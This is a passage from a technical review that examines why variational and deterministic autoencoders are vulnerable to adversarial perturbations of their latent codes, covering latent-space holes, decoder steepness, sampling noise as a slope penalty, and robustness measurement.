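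*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) replaces the step-by-step search with a network trained to take a recording's code and output a bounded change to it. A frozen decoder then turns the changed code back into sound. The attack's targets include systems that verify a speaker's identity. Training requires gradients through both the decoder and the target system, but afterwards the attacker needs only one pass through the network for each recording. LatentPoison also learns its change in advance, but it applies the same offset to every face, while this network can fit the change to each recording.

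## Why does a variational autoencoder's latent space have gaps and steep changes?

Finding a damaging code by gradient descent doesn't explain why it lies so close to an ordinary one. Lu and Chen attribute this to the VAE's probabilistic latent space. They say that too little training data leaves holes between the codes, the prior may not suit the data, and the distribution of codes may be discontinuous. A model can have one of these faults without the others. The mismatch with the prior is the easiest to define, because it is already part of the VAE's loss.

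### Splitting the KL term

Training averages the KL term over all N images. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, rearranged this average. Write q(z|xₙ) for the posterior of image n and q(z) for the aggregated posterior, the average of all N posteriors. The average KL term is

(1/N) Σ E[ln q(z|xₙ) − ln p(z)]

where E is the average over codes drawn from the posterior of image n. Subtracting ln q(z) and adding it back gives two sums:

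(1/N) Σ E[ln q(z|xₙ) − ln q(z)] + (1/N) Σ E[ln q(z) − ln p(z)]

The first sum measures how much more probable a code is for its own image than for an image picked at random. This is the mutual information between images and codes. It is 0 if every image has the same posterior and reaches its maximum, ln N, if every code identifies its image. For the second sum, note that picking an image at random and then drawing from its posterior amounts to drawing from q(z). The second sum is therefore the KL divergence between the aggregated posterior and the prior, so

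average KL = information + mismatch

A decoder cannot rebuild an image without information about it, so the part of the KL term that measures this information is unavoidable. The other part measures the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Hoffman and Johnson point out that this mismatch could in principle fall to zero without any loss of reconstruction quality. But the loss contains only the sum of the two parts, so training does not penalize the mismatch separately.

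In *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder*, Ye, Pei and colleagues (2025) show that the average KL penalty can fall without the codes as a whole matching the prior. Suppose half the images have codes that follow the prior perfectly, while the codes of the other half stay wherever reconstruction works best. The average penalty is half what it would be if no codes had moved, but the codes now form two separate populations. Ye and colleagues conclude that the KL term places no explicit constraint on the aggregated posterior. That is slightly too strong, because the average KL is the sum of this mismatch with the prior and the information the codes carry about their images. Information is never negative, so the mismatch can't exceed the average KL. This limit has little effect, however, if the KL term has a tiny weight, and they note that VAEs for latent diffusion (image generators that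 work on codes) often use a weight of about one millionth.

### Two clusters that pass for one Gaussian

Suppose each code has a single entry and the dataset has two equally common images, whose posteriors are Gaussians with means −1 and 1 and variance 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1). Together, the codes have mean 0 and variance 1.01, almost exactly those of the standard Gaussian prior. But there is a gap between −0.5 and 0.5, which contains 38% of samples from the prior and only about 3 in 10 million codes.

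Each image's KL term is again 2.31 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Of this, ln 2, or 0.69 nats, is the information a code carries about which of the two images it came from. The other 1.61 nats are the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior.

Widening both posteriors to a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves 0.63 nats of information and only 0.19 nats of mismatch. The middle region now holds 16% of the codes, so most of the gap has closed. But 2.3% of codes land on the wrong side of zero, where the decoder is likely to produce the other image. Training for accurate reconstruction therefore favours narrow posteriors, which leave a gap between them.

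The gaps and steep changes come partly from the Gaussian shape of the posteriors. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) shows that if the posteriors could take any shape and the networks could compute any function, an ideal VAE would divide the latent space into tiles, one for each training image, all equally probable under the prior. With two images and one latent dimension, one image would get the negative numbers and the other the positive ones. The KL term would be 0.69 nats, all of it information about which image was encoded, and there would be no gap. A Gaussian can't fill half a line and stop at zero, so real posteriors leave space between them or overlap. Where they overlap, the decoder's best output is an average of the images, which looks blurred.

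The tiled solution has a fault of its own, since its decoder must switch from one image to the other exactly at zero.

### Gaps, tails and steep slopes

During training, the decoder receives only codes drawn from posteriors. If no posterior puts codes in a region, the loss doesn't constrain the decoder's output there, which Rezende and Viola call the "holes problem". The output may be a smudge or a blend, but it may also be a good picture, because networks often generalise to inputs they weren't trained on.

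A code of 4 in the example also lies far from any training code, but it is in a low-density tail of the prior, which gives values beyond ±4 a probability of only 0.006%. The prior and the distribution of codes do not really differ there, but the decoder has had just as little training there as in a hole. Lu and Chen mention both holes and low-density areas as sources of bad output.

Steepness is a property of the decoder and doesn't indicate where the codes lie. A neural decoder built from standard layers is continuous, so "discontinuity" in this literature means a large but finite slope. If the decoder's output changes by 10 across a strip of latent space 0.2 wide, the slope must be at least 50 somewhere in the strip.

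A gap can make the decoder less steep. In the two-cluster example, nearly all codes lie within 0.3 of −1 or 1, which leaves a strip 1.4 wide between them. If the two outputs are 10 apart, the decoder can change from one to the other across the strip with a slope of about 7. Closing the gap by moving codes into the strip leaves less room for this change, so the slope has to be steeper.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove a general version of this. They consider any continuous network with bounded slope that turns samples from a standard Gaussian into data. If the data form two equally large, round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation s and centres a distance D apart, an exact match requires a slope somewhere of at least

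s · exp(D² / 8s²)

For s = 1, the bound is 7.4 when the centres are 4 apart and 90 when they are 6 apart. At a distance of 20, which Salmona and colleagues tested on one-dimensional data, it is about 5 × 10²¹. No trained network reaches such a slope, and their VAE stayed far below it and produced many samples between the clusters. A decoder that maps one connected cloud of codes to separate clusters can therefore be steep or produce outputs between them, and in practice it does some of both.

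The theorem is limited as evidence about attacks because it guarantees only that there is a steep place somewhere, which may be far from the code the attacker has intercepted. It also matters only if the data form separate clusters. When Salmona and colleagues trained on real MNIST images of 3s and 7s, the two digits were less separated than in their artificial data, and the VAE did better. They suggest that CelebA may have no well-separated clusters, because generators of this type do well on it. Steep changes of the kind the theorem describes are therefore more plausible for digits than for faces.

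### What each fault offers an attacker

A gap matters to an attacker only if it lies within the attack budget and decodes badly. Starting from the cluster centre at 1 with a budget of 0.5, the attacker can reach a code of 0.5, which is five posterior standard deviations away. The decoder will almost never have received such a code from that cluster in training. But if its output changes evenly across the strip between the clusters, it has moved by only 1.4 of the 10 units that separate the two pictures. With a budget of 2, the attacker can reach the centre of the other cluster, where the decoder produces a good picture, but of what that cluster represents.

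The decoder's output can change steeply even where there is no gap in the training codes. If the attacker's code lies 0.05 outside the 0.2-wide strip, a change of 0.25 carries it across the strip and moves the output by the full 10 units, whether or not the strip is full of training codes.

A shift of five standard deviations is also less extreme in a longer code. If a code has 128 entries, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, a typical sample lies 1.13 from the posterior mean. A code shifted by five standard deviations, or 0.5, is closer to the mean and has a higher probability density. But random sampling spreads the distance over all 128 directions, while an attacker can put the whole 0.5 into the direction that affects the decoder's output most. A damaging code can therefore lie in a region of high probability density and still differ from any code the decoder received in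 training.

### How large is the mismatch in trained models?

In 2016, Hoffman and Johnson measured both parts of the KL term, in nats, in VAEs trained on a black-and-white version of MNIST.

| Entries in the code | Average KL | Information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

A code can carry at most 11.00 nats of information about which of the 60,000 training images it came from. Codes with ten entries carry 10.82 nats, which narrows the choice to the equivalent of 1.2 images, compared with about 45 for codes with two entries. Individual posteriors in the larger models hardly overlap. The mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior is almost absent at two entries but makes up nearly half of the KL term at ten and at twenty. Two-dimensional plots of a latent space may therefore give too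 favourable an impression of longer codes.

A large mismatch between the codes and the prior does not prove that there are gaps. A mismatch of 8.35 nats could mean that the codes follow the prior in regions that hold only 1/4,200 of its probability and are absent everywhere else. But a single Gaussian twice as wide as the prior in all ten entries has no gaps, and its mismatch would be 8.1 nats.

*Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) explains why training tolerates the mismatch. The decoder has an adjustable output width, and the square of that width, γ, shrinks as reconstructions improve. Near the optimum, the loss behaves like ½(d − r) ln γ, where d is the number of pixels and r is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. For MNIST, d is 784. If r were 10, halving γ would lower the loss by 268 nats, far more than could be saved by removing a mismatch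 of 8 or 9 nats. The pressure to improve reconstructions at the expense of the mismatch is weaker in models with a fixed width, such as those trained with an ordinary squared-error loss.

Dai and Wipf also tested whether the mismatch affects pictures. They trained a second, small VAE on the codes of the first so that they could draw new codes from roughly where the encoder puts them. They scored the decoded pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features of an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. Drawing codes from the second VAE instead of the prior lowered FID from 54.5 to 12.6 on MNIST, from 60.0 to 29.3 on FashionMNIST and from 60.5 to 44.4 on CelebA, but only from 76.7 to 72.9 on CIFAR-10. The second VAE also reduced the MMD between codes and prior, from 2.85 to 0.43 on MNIST and from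 7.42 to 0.29 on CelebA.

The mismatch still appears in recent work. In *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) kept a trained VAE's decoder and replaced the standard Gaussian prior with a learned one. The MMD fell from 0.353 to 0.245 (these values aren't comparable with Dai and Wipf's, because MMD depends on the kernel). FID fell from 19.3 to 8.1 on MNIST and from 48.7 to 35.9 on CelebA. Since the decoder was the same in both cases, the improvement must come from the choice of codes. They also varied the weight of the KL term. A very high weight made the mismatch negligible, but the images were poor because the VAE had not learned to reconstruct well.

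These experiments are good evidence that image VAEs decode badly in regions that are likely under the prior. But they sample codes from the prior, whereas a latent attacker starts from the code of a real image and has to stay near it. The FID scores don't measure how far the badly decoded regions are from the codes of real images.

### Holes in text VAEs

Two studies examined the latent space of VAEs that encode sentences, but they used "hole" in different senses. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (Xu, Cheung and Cao, 2019) used it for regions with few codes. Its VAE compressed each restaurant review into a code with 80 entries, one of which alone predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the review was positive. The researchers changed that entry in 1,000 test codes by one standard deviation, by two, or to the most extreme value in the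 training data. Small changes did not alter the sentiment, while the largest reversed it but lost the content. For example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service.

Xu and colleagues calculated the density of each altered code under the aggregated posterior, which they built from the posteriors of the training sentences. Codes that had been changed more landed in sparser regions. The team also used a topological test to check whether the densely populated part of the latent space is connected. For an image VAE it was a single piece, apart from noise at the finest scale, while for the text VAE it was split into many pieces.

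The density measurements alone can't show that sparseness caused the failures, because a larger change to the code also takes it further from the original sentence. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence by building a VAE that confines part of its code to a small region, which training fills evenly. Altering codes within that region hardly changed their density, and the edited sentences kept their content much better. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the new model also differs from the old one in other ways. For images, the connected latent space is a reason to doubt that large empty regions are the main problem.

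In *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, Li, Peng and Lin (2021) used "hole" to mean a place in the latent space where the output changes steeply. They moved through the space in steps of a hundredth of the smallest posterior standard deviation and, at each step, divided the change in output by the change in code. They counted a step as a hole if this ratio was an outlier among the ratios they had measured. They tested five kinds of VAE on four datasets and collected 10,000 holes for each combination. In one example, the latent space was more than 5 wide, and a cube with sides of about 0.1 contained over 200 holes.

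Li and colleagues judged the decoded sentences by their perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns a text a lower probability. Sentences from holes had a perplexity 1% to 15% higher than sentences from smooth places next to them, and the difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 combinations. Sentences from an untrained decoder had a far higher perplexity. For a basic VAE trained on Yelp reviews, perplexity was 428 in holes, 386 beside them and 18,241 for the untrained decoder.

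Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that holes are empty of information. But they define holes as places of steep change, and they searched only inside cubes drawn around training codes. They therefore didn't test the sparse regions that Xu and colleagues described, and both findings can be true. The outlier rule also limits what "dense" means here, because it selects the steepest steps in any latent space where steepness varies, whether or not those steps are steep in absolute terms.

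An attacker would care more that a hole and its neighbour often decoded to unrelated sentences, such as "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". Each sentence reads acceptably, so perplexity shows little damage, although a receiver would get the wrong message. Text exaggerates the effect, however, because a text decoder ends by choosing words, and its choice can change abruptly even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Li and colleagues left image VAEs to future work.

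### Steepness in image decoders

In a small example with images, Dai and Wipf added noise to a trained VAE's code along different directions and measured how much the decoded image varied. Where the posterior variance was 1.00, the variance of the image was 0, meaning that noise in that direction had no effect. The image variance was 37.7 where the posterior variance was 0.02, and 357 where it was 0.01. The decoder's output depends on the directions that the encoder encodes precisely, so a small change along one of them has a large effect on the image, even without a gap in the latent space.

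Since 2025, developers of image generators have had a practical reason to measure how sensitive a decoder is to changes in the code, because latent diffusion models produce codes that are slightly wrong. *Robust Latent Matters* (2025) measures image quality after deliberately disturbing the code, in 15 combinations of settings, and defines a decoder's robustness by the ratio of output change to code change. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) traces invalid images to a collapse of the latent variance. The autoencoder reconstructs very well, but its posteriors have become so narrow that small errors in a code seriously damage the image. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) also identifies the decoder Jacobian as the cause of excessive responses, in a newer type of model that builds its codes from the features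 of an image-recognition network.

*RAC* (2026) compares a four-step decoder with TAESD, a small single-step decoder, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Both use codes of 4 × 32 × 32 entries, and the test adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the spread of each model's codes. The four-step decoder's output changed 44.6% to 80.2% less in squared error. How steeply a picture responds to changes in its code therefore depends heavily on the decoder's design.

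All these tests used random disturbances or errors from a generator, so they probably understate what a deliberate attack could do. But they show that steepness remains a problem in current image decoders, not just in the small VAEs of the older studies.

### Did Lu and Chen's attacks land in gaps?

Lu and Chen's explanation is based on a schematic drawing of a latent space with holes in it and on earlier papers, including *Taming VAEs*. They did not measure how many training codes lay near the codes their attacks produced, so they did not show that those codes fell in holes.

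The closest thing to such a measurement is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. On FashionMNIST and CelebA, the attacked codes seem to scatter over a smaller area than the originals, which Lu and Chen interpret as a sign that attacks make the pictures less diverse. The plots don't particularly support the idea that the codes moved into gaps, and they could hardly do so, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but distorts distances and densities. An attack that pushes every picture towards the same black square would also draw the codes together, whether or not the latent space had gaps.

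Lu and Chen's comparison of three VAEs doesn't fit the mismatch explanation well either. The MMD-VAE's regulariser directly penalises the difference between codes and prior, so the model should have fewer gaps than the standard VAE and be more robust. But it was the least robust of the three against the black-target attack on MNIST. Its SSIM-based AADDC score (higher means more robust) was 0.305, compared with 0.378 for the standard VAE and 0.514 for the SWT-VAE. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they don't report how closely each model's codes matched the prior.

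Xu and colleagues' density calculation could directly test whether gaps or steep changes explain the attacks, by comparing the density at each attacked code with the density at codes altered by random changes of the same size. If both kinds of code lay in equally populated regions but only the attacked ones decoded badly, steepness would be the better explanation. Until someone runs this test, the attacks show that small VAEs have damaging codes near ordinary ones, but the cause is unknown.

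### What a deterministic autoencoder shares

A DAE's regulariser acts on the codes as a group, so it penalises only the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) describes this as minimising the KL divergence between the two, with a deterministic encoder and decoder. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder*, change a VAE's objective in a similar way because they blame the standard objective for "pockets/holes" in the latent distribution. In theory, a DAE should therefore have a smaller mismatch than a standard VAE.

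How much smaller depends on whether the regulariser can detect a gap. Suppose a DAE's codes form the two clusters from the earlier example, and the MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of width h, exp(−(a − b)²/2h²). The squared MMD between the codes and the prior is 0.31 for h = 0.25, 0.04 for h = 1 and 0.00001 for h = 4. With a wide kernel, the MMD is almost zero despite a gap where the prior puts 38% of its probability. Longer codes make gaps harder to detect. Lu and Chen trained with batches of 64 images, and 64 points represent a 128-dimensional distribution only very roughly.

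A DAE may even have empty regions that a VAE avoids. If a code has more entries than the data need, a VAE fills the spare ones with noise, which the decoder learns to ignore. A deterministic encoder adds no noise, so its codes can lie on a thin sheet, with space on either side where the decoder is untrained. This is why, according to Dai and Wipf, an ordinary autoencoder can't replace the first VAE in their two-stage method. They also tested a Wasserstein autoencoder with an MMD penalty, which usually has a deterministic encoder. With 64 entries, its samples from the prior had an FID of 115.0 on MNIST and 101.7 on FashionMNIST, compared with 54.5 and 60.0 for their VAE with adjustable width (lower is better). They attribute this to the model's sensitivity to the number of entries, which was probably far too high for such simple images.

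*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related problem in modern image decoders trained on exact codes. Slight errors in generated codes fall outside the decoder's training distribution and degrade the image. Training the decoder on noisy codes helped but reduced fine detail. These models are not DAEs in Lu and Chen's sense because they have no prior for their codes to match, but their decoders also train without sampling noise.

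Both variational and deterministic autoencoders can have steep decoders. The theorem of Salmona and colleagues applies to a decoder fed with Gaussian codes, however the encoder produced them, so a DAE that matched the prior perfectly would face the same bound. A deterministic autoencoder without a regulariser can also become steeper by shrinking its codes. If all codes shrink by a factor of ten, the decoder needs slopes ten times as large to produce the same pictures, and a perturbation of the same size changes the output ten times as much. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) found that the variance of a text autoencoder's codes collapsed towards zero unless training added noise to the decoder's input. A regulariser that ties the codes to a standard Gaussian prevents this shrinkage but still allows steep slopes between clusters.

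Ghosh and colleagues, in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2020), question whether a smooth latent space requires the variational framework. The evidence on gaps does not suggest that the framework is necessary, or that removing the sampling step alone would make a latent space safe from attack. If deterministic models do resist latent attacks better, the slopes of their decoders are a more likely explanation than an absence of gaps.

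## Does sampling noise in training make the decoder less sensitive?

During training, a VAE's decoder receives the code μ plus noise and must rebuild the original image, so the loss rises if small changes in the code greatly change the output. A deterministic autoencoder is trained without this noise, so its loss does not penalize this sensitivity in the same way. This suggests that VAEs should resist latent attacks better, but the size of the effect depends on how much noise remains at the end of training.

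### Noise as a penalty on slope

Take one image x and write r = x − dec(μ) for the reconstruction error without noise. Let sⱼ be the decoder's slope for entry j of the code, meaning how far the output moves per unit change in that entry (the length of column j of the Jacobian J). For small noise, dec(μ + σ⊙ζ) is roughly dec(μ) + J(σ⊙ζ). Averaging the squared error over ζ removes every term in which a noise value appears only once, because the noise values are independent and have mean zero. What remains is

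E‖x − dec(z)‖² ≈ ‖r‖² + Σ σⱼ² sⱼ²

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) obtain the same noise term in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. To first order in σ², sampling adds a penalty on the decoder's squared slope in each latent entry, weighted by that entry's noise variance.

This leaves out a term of the same order, which multiplies r by the decoder's curvature. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which adds noise to the brain recordings that a speech decoder reads, gives two cases where this term vanishes: the network is locally linear, or its fit is nearly correct and r is therefore close to zero. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, note that a decoder built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU has zero curvature almost everywhere.

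### How much noise survives training

Training can lower the penalty by flattening the decoder or by shrinking σ. In a standard VAE, the KL term makes shrinking σ costly. If the decoder's output has Gaussian noise of variance γ, the part of the loss that depends on σⱼ is

σⱼ² sⱼ² / 2γ + ½(σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

Setting its derivative with respect to σⱼ² to zero gives the best noise level for a given slope:

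σⱼ² = 1 / (1 + sⱼ²/γ)

Kumar and Poole derive this in matrix form, with the weight β of the KL term in place of γ. On MNIST, they compared the posteriors of trained VAEs with the decoder Jacobians and found that the two sides of the formula often stayed close. (Their experimental section equates β with an output variance of 1/β, which contradicts their own formula. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) agrees with the formula.)

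Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder that turns two code entries, a and b, into the outputs 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. The squared slopes sum to 50 for a and 3 for b. With γ = 1, the formula gives a standard deviation σ of 0.14 for a and 0.5 for b. An attacker who changes a by 0.5 moves the output by 3.5, while the same change to b moves it by 0.87. An attack therefore does the most damage when it changes entries with a small σ.

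Dai and Wipf's measurements on a trained VAE follow this order. But the image variance was 9.5 times as large at a posterior variance of 0.01 as at 0.02, while the formula predicts a factor of about 2, or at most 5 allowing for rounding. The formula seems to predict which entries are sensitive better than it predicts how sensitive they are.

If the decoder ignores an entry, its slope is zero, σ rises to 1, and changing that entry does not affect the output. *λ-VAE* (2026) reports 378 such entries out of 512 in a standard VAE with a powerful decoder. Random noise of equal strength in every entry would put almost three quarters of its squared length into those 378, whereas a gradient attack would not change them.

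The noise also affects which directions are sensitive. A VAE's posterior has a separate σ for each entry of the code, so noise adds the least reconstruction error when the decoder's sensitive directions line up with single entries. When Rolínek and colleagues rotated the code in their example by 45 degrees, the minimum error added by noise more than doubled. They also scored trained decoders on their distance from perfect alignment, where lower is better. On FashionMNIST the score was 1.36 for a VAE, 1.87 for a plain autoencoder and 2.11 for a random decoder. On MNIST the gap was smaller, with 1.59 for the VAE and 1.83 for the plain autoencoder. Alignment makes no difference to an attacker with a Euclidean budget, but an attacker with a box budget gains most when a sensitive direction is spread over many entries, so a VAE should be somewhat less vulnerable to box-budget attacks.

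Because a VAE can reduce its noise where the decoder is steep, the penalty on slope is weakest where a defender needs it most. Substituting the best σ into the loss leaves a penalty of ½ ln(1 + sⱼ²/γ) for each entry. Doubling a slope from 10√γ to 20√γ adds 0.69 nats, and doubling it again adds another 0.69. If σ were fixed at 0.1, these steps would add 1.5 and 6 nats.

### A linear example

A model simple enough to solve by hand gives an idea of the size of the effect. The result is derived mathematically, without experiments on real autoencoders.

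Suppose the data are single Gaussian numbers x with mean 0 and variance 1, and the code has one entry. Hold the total variance of the codes at 1, as a regulariser that matches them to a standard Gaussian would. The encoder multiplies x by a and adds noise of variance σ², so a² + σ² = 1. The linear decoder with the smallest squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of x and z divided by the variance of z:

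slope = a = √(1 − σ²)

With σ² = 0.2, the slope is 0.894, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves the output by 0.447. A deterministic code has σ = 0 and a slope of 1, so the same attacker moves the output by 0.5. The theory therefore predicts that the VAE is slightly less sensitive, but its mean squared reconstruction error is 0.2 instead of 0.

These numbers also satisfy the formula for the best σ if γ = 0.2, so they describe a fully trained linear VAE. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that the best linear VAE matches probabilistic PCA, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most, and this extends the comparison to data with many dimensions. In a direction where the data have variance λ, the VAE's slope is √(λ − γ) and the deterministic model's is √λ. With λ = 25 and γ still 0.2, the slopes are 4.98 and 5, a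 difference of only 0.4%. An attacker uses the steepest direction, which is where the VAE's advantage is smallest.

### When the regulariser sees only the batch

The predicted advantage disappears if σ goes to zero. The KL term prevents this, but other measures of distance from the prior penalize small σ less strongly, even when applied to each input separately. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) shows that a Wasserstein penalty, based on the cost of moving one distribution onto another, discourages shrinking variance less than KL does as the variance approaches zero.

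MMD and the Shapiro–Wilk test assess only the batch of codes as a whole. In the linear example, the codes as a group are exactly standard Gaussian for every σ from 0 to just below 1, so neither regulariser favours one of these values over another. The reconstruction error is σ², so training favours σ = 0. With real data, some noise may still help the codes fill gaps and match the prior, but nothing prevents the noise from falling to zero.

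Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin (2018), in *On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, found that a random encoder can lose almost all its noise during training. They first trained models with a two-entry code on images of a grey square that varied only in brightness. The random encoder used one entry for brightness and filled the other with noise, as they had hoped. But when they trained models with an MMD penalty and Gaussian encoders on CelebA, the variances fell towards zero for almost all entries and images. The largest log-variance in a batch was typically below −10, which means a σ below 0.007. With 64-entry codes, the random and deterministic models had nearly the same FID, 71.1 and 71.6.

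Rubenstein and colleagues kept the encoder random by penalising the absolute value of each log-variance, which draws σ back towards 1. They were unsure what caused the collapse and suspected either the optimisation or a weakness of MMD. The linear example shows that the collapse can happen even when optimisation succeeds, because zero noise can be the true optimum.

If σ collapsed in Lu and Chen's MMD-VAE and SWT-VAE, each of their matched pairs consists of two practically deterministic models, and any difference in robustness must have a cause other than sampling noise, such as a different course of training.

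A KL term with a very small weight also leaves little noise. *SpeeDiff* (2026) measured the average log-variance in an autoencoder for image generation at several KL weights. The last column gives each average converted to a standard deviation.

| KL weight | Average log-variance | Corresponding σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −123.31 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.000001 | −13.26 | 0.0013 |
| 0.00001 | −6.87 | 0.032 |
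| 0.0001 | −2.13 | 0.34 |

The weight of 0.00001 gave the best generated images. At that setting the model is still called a VAE, but its decoder trains on codes with almost no sampling noise.

The table also suggests that the decoder's slopes fell. Under the formula, a weight 100 times larger would have raised the variance at most 100-fold if the slopes had stayed the same. Between the second row and the last, the variance rose about 68,000-fold. If the formula holds here, typical slopes fell by a factor of about 26. This is an inference, because *SpeeDiff*'s figures include no direct measurement of slope.

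Some developers now control the noise directly. *Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion* (2024) sets the noise level instead of letting the encoder learn it, because the variance of some channels tends to collapse in ordinary VAEs. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* adds a loss term that makes the variance settle at a value inversely proportional to the decoder's sensitivity. The KL optimum adapts in the same way, since σ² is close to γ/s² for steep slopes, although the paper describes the KL term as imposing the same constraint everywhere and presents adaptation as an advantage of its own loss. In practice, the two terms differ in how strongly they resist collapse at the loss weights developers use.

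### Replacing the noise with an explicit penalty

If noise works as a slope penalty, a deterministic autoencoder can include such a penalty in its loss. Ghosh and colleagues took this route in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*. They began with a VAE whose noise has a fixed variance, then removed the noise and trained with

loss = reconstruction error + β · ½‖z‖² + λ · decoder penalty

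The middle term keeps the codes from growing without limit, and β and λ are adjustable weights. Lu and Chen say this regularised autoencoder still injects noise, but that description fits the fixed-variance VAE it was derived from.

Ghosh and colleagues tried three ways to regularise the decoder. The gradient penalty adds the decoder's squared slope at each training code to the loss. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which limits how much any layer can stretch its input. Weight decay penalises large weights, which affects the slope indirectly. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) explains that the product of the layers' weight norms limits the slope of the whole network, so smaller weights lower the limit.

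The gradient penalty does not have the same effect as a VAE's noise. Kumar and Poole show that it crudely approximates the logarithmic penalty above, and only for shallow slopes. At a slope of 10√γ, the logarithmic penalty is 2.3 nats and the squared one is 50. A gradient penalty of similar weight should therefore flatten steep directions much more than sampling does, which would favour the deterministic model. Kumar and Poole also trained a deterministic autoencoder with an approximation to the logarithmic penalty. On CelebA, its samples had FID scores close to those of a VAE, so sampling seems to matter little for image quality when the penalty is applied.

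Ghosh and colleagues also tested image quality and ran no attacks. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to each model's codes, drew new codes from the mixture and decoded them.

| Model | FID on MNIST | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 17.66 | 45.52 |
| Fixed-variance VAE | 17.87 | 49.30 |
| Gradient penalty | 11.54 | 45.63 |
| Spectral normalisation | 11.74 | 40.95 |
| Weight decay | 8.69 | 47.97 |
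| Plain autoencoder | 10.66 | 45.10 |

None of the penalties was consistently best, and the plain autoencoder did about as well as the others. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a sign that neural networks are surprisingly smooth without explicit regularisation. This is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because FID measures typical samples and can miss a steep direction that only a deliberate search would find.

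An autoencoder described as "deterministic" may still train its decoder with noise. In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) propose a deterministic autoencoder but add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its codes during training. A VAE adds the same amount of noise to code entries that its decoder ignores, but the effect of this noise depends on how widely the codes are spread.

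### What later work found

Noise can make a decoder much less sensitive if training cannot reduce it. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* fine-tuned a decoder on codes with random noise of up to 0.2. When the test codes had noise of 0.1, the original decoder's peak signal-to-noise ratio fell from 32.3 to 17.7 decibels, and the fine-tuned decoder's fell from 30.9 to 23.8. *CRoCoDiL* (2026) also found a more gradual decline in a text decoder trained with noise. Both tests used random noise rather than a deliberate attack.

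Even with fixed noise, an encoder trained alongside the decoder can weaken its effect by spreading the codes further apart, as the text autoencoder in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* did. *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025) blends each code with noise instead of adding noise to it. At high noise levels, the blend contains little of the original code, however large that code is.

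Sampling noise in training has not made the decoders of current image VAEs equally sensitive in all directions. *RB-LDC* (Jeong, Jeon and Kim, 2026) measured the decoder of VA-VAE after rescaling the codes to have equal variance in every direction. The decoder's squared response was 408 times as large in the most sensitive direction of a code block as in the least sensitive, a factor of about 20 in slope.

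### Beyond the reach of the noise

The slope penalty describes the decoder only within about σ of the training codes. In the formula Jeong and colleagues use for expected damage, the error can grow faster than the slope term, with the cube of the disturbance rather than its square. Lu and Chen allow disturbances of up to 1 or 2, many times larger than a σ of 0.1 or 0.03.

Suppose σ is 0.1 for one entry of the code, and the decoder's output stays constant up to 0.3 from μ, then changes by 10 between 0.3 and 0.5. The noise rarely reaches that far, so this change adds only about 0.005 to the expected squared error. An attacker who can move the entry by 0.5 gets the full change of 10. A decoder that spread the same change evenly from 0 to 0.5 would have a slope of 20 and add 4 to the expected squared error, nearly 800 times as much. Training with noise could therefore favour a decoder that is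 flat around each code and steep just beyond, unless the codes of other images lie there.

*Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) gives a reason to expect fewer such abrupt changes in a VAE decoder's output. The VAE's loss also rises when the true distribution of codes for an image departs from the Gaussian that the encoder assumes, and this discourages strong curvature in the decoder. But this effect, too, applies mainly around codes that are likely under the posterior, and an attacker can choose codes outside that region.

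## How can latent robustness be measured fairly?

Researchers can count how often an attack changes a classifier's label, but a decoder's image degrades gradually, with no agreed point at which it counts as ruined. They therefore plot a distortion curve, with attack size on the horizontal axis and image damage on the vertical axis. A more robust model's curve rises more slowly.

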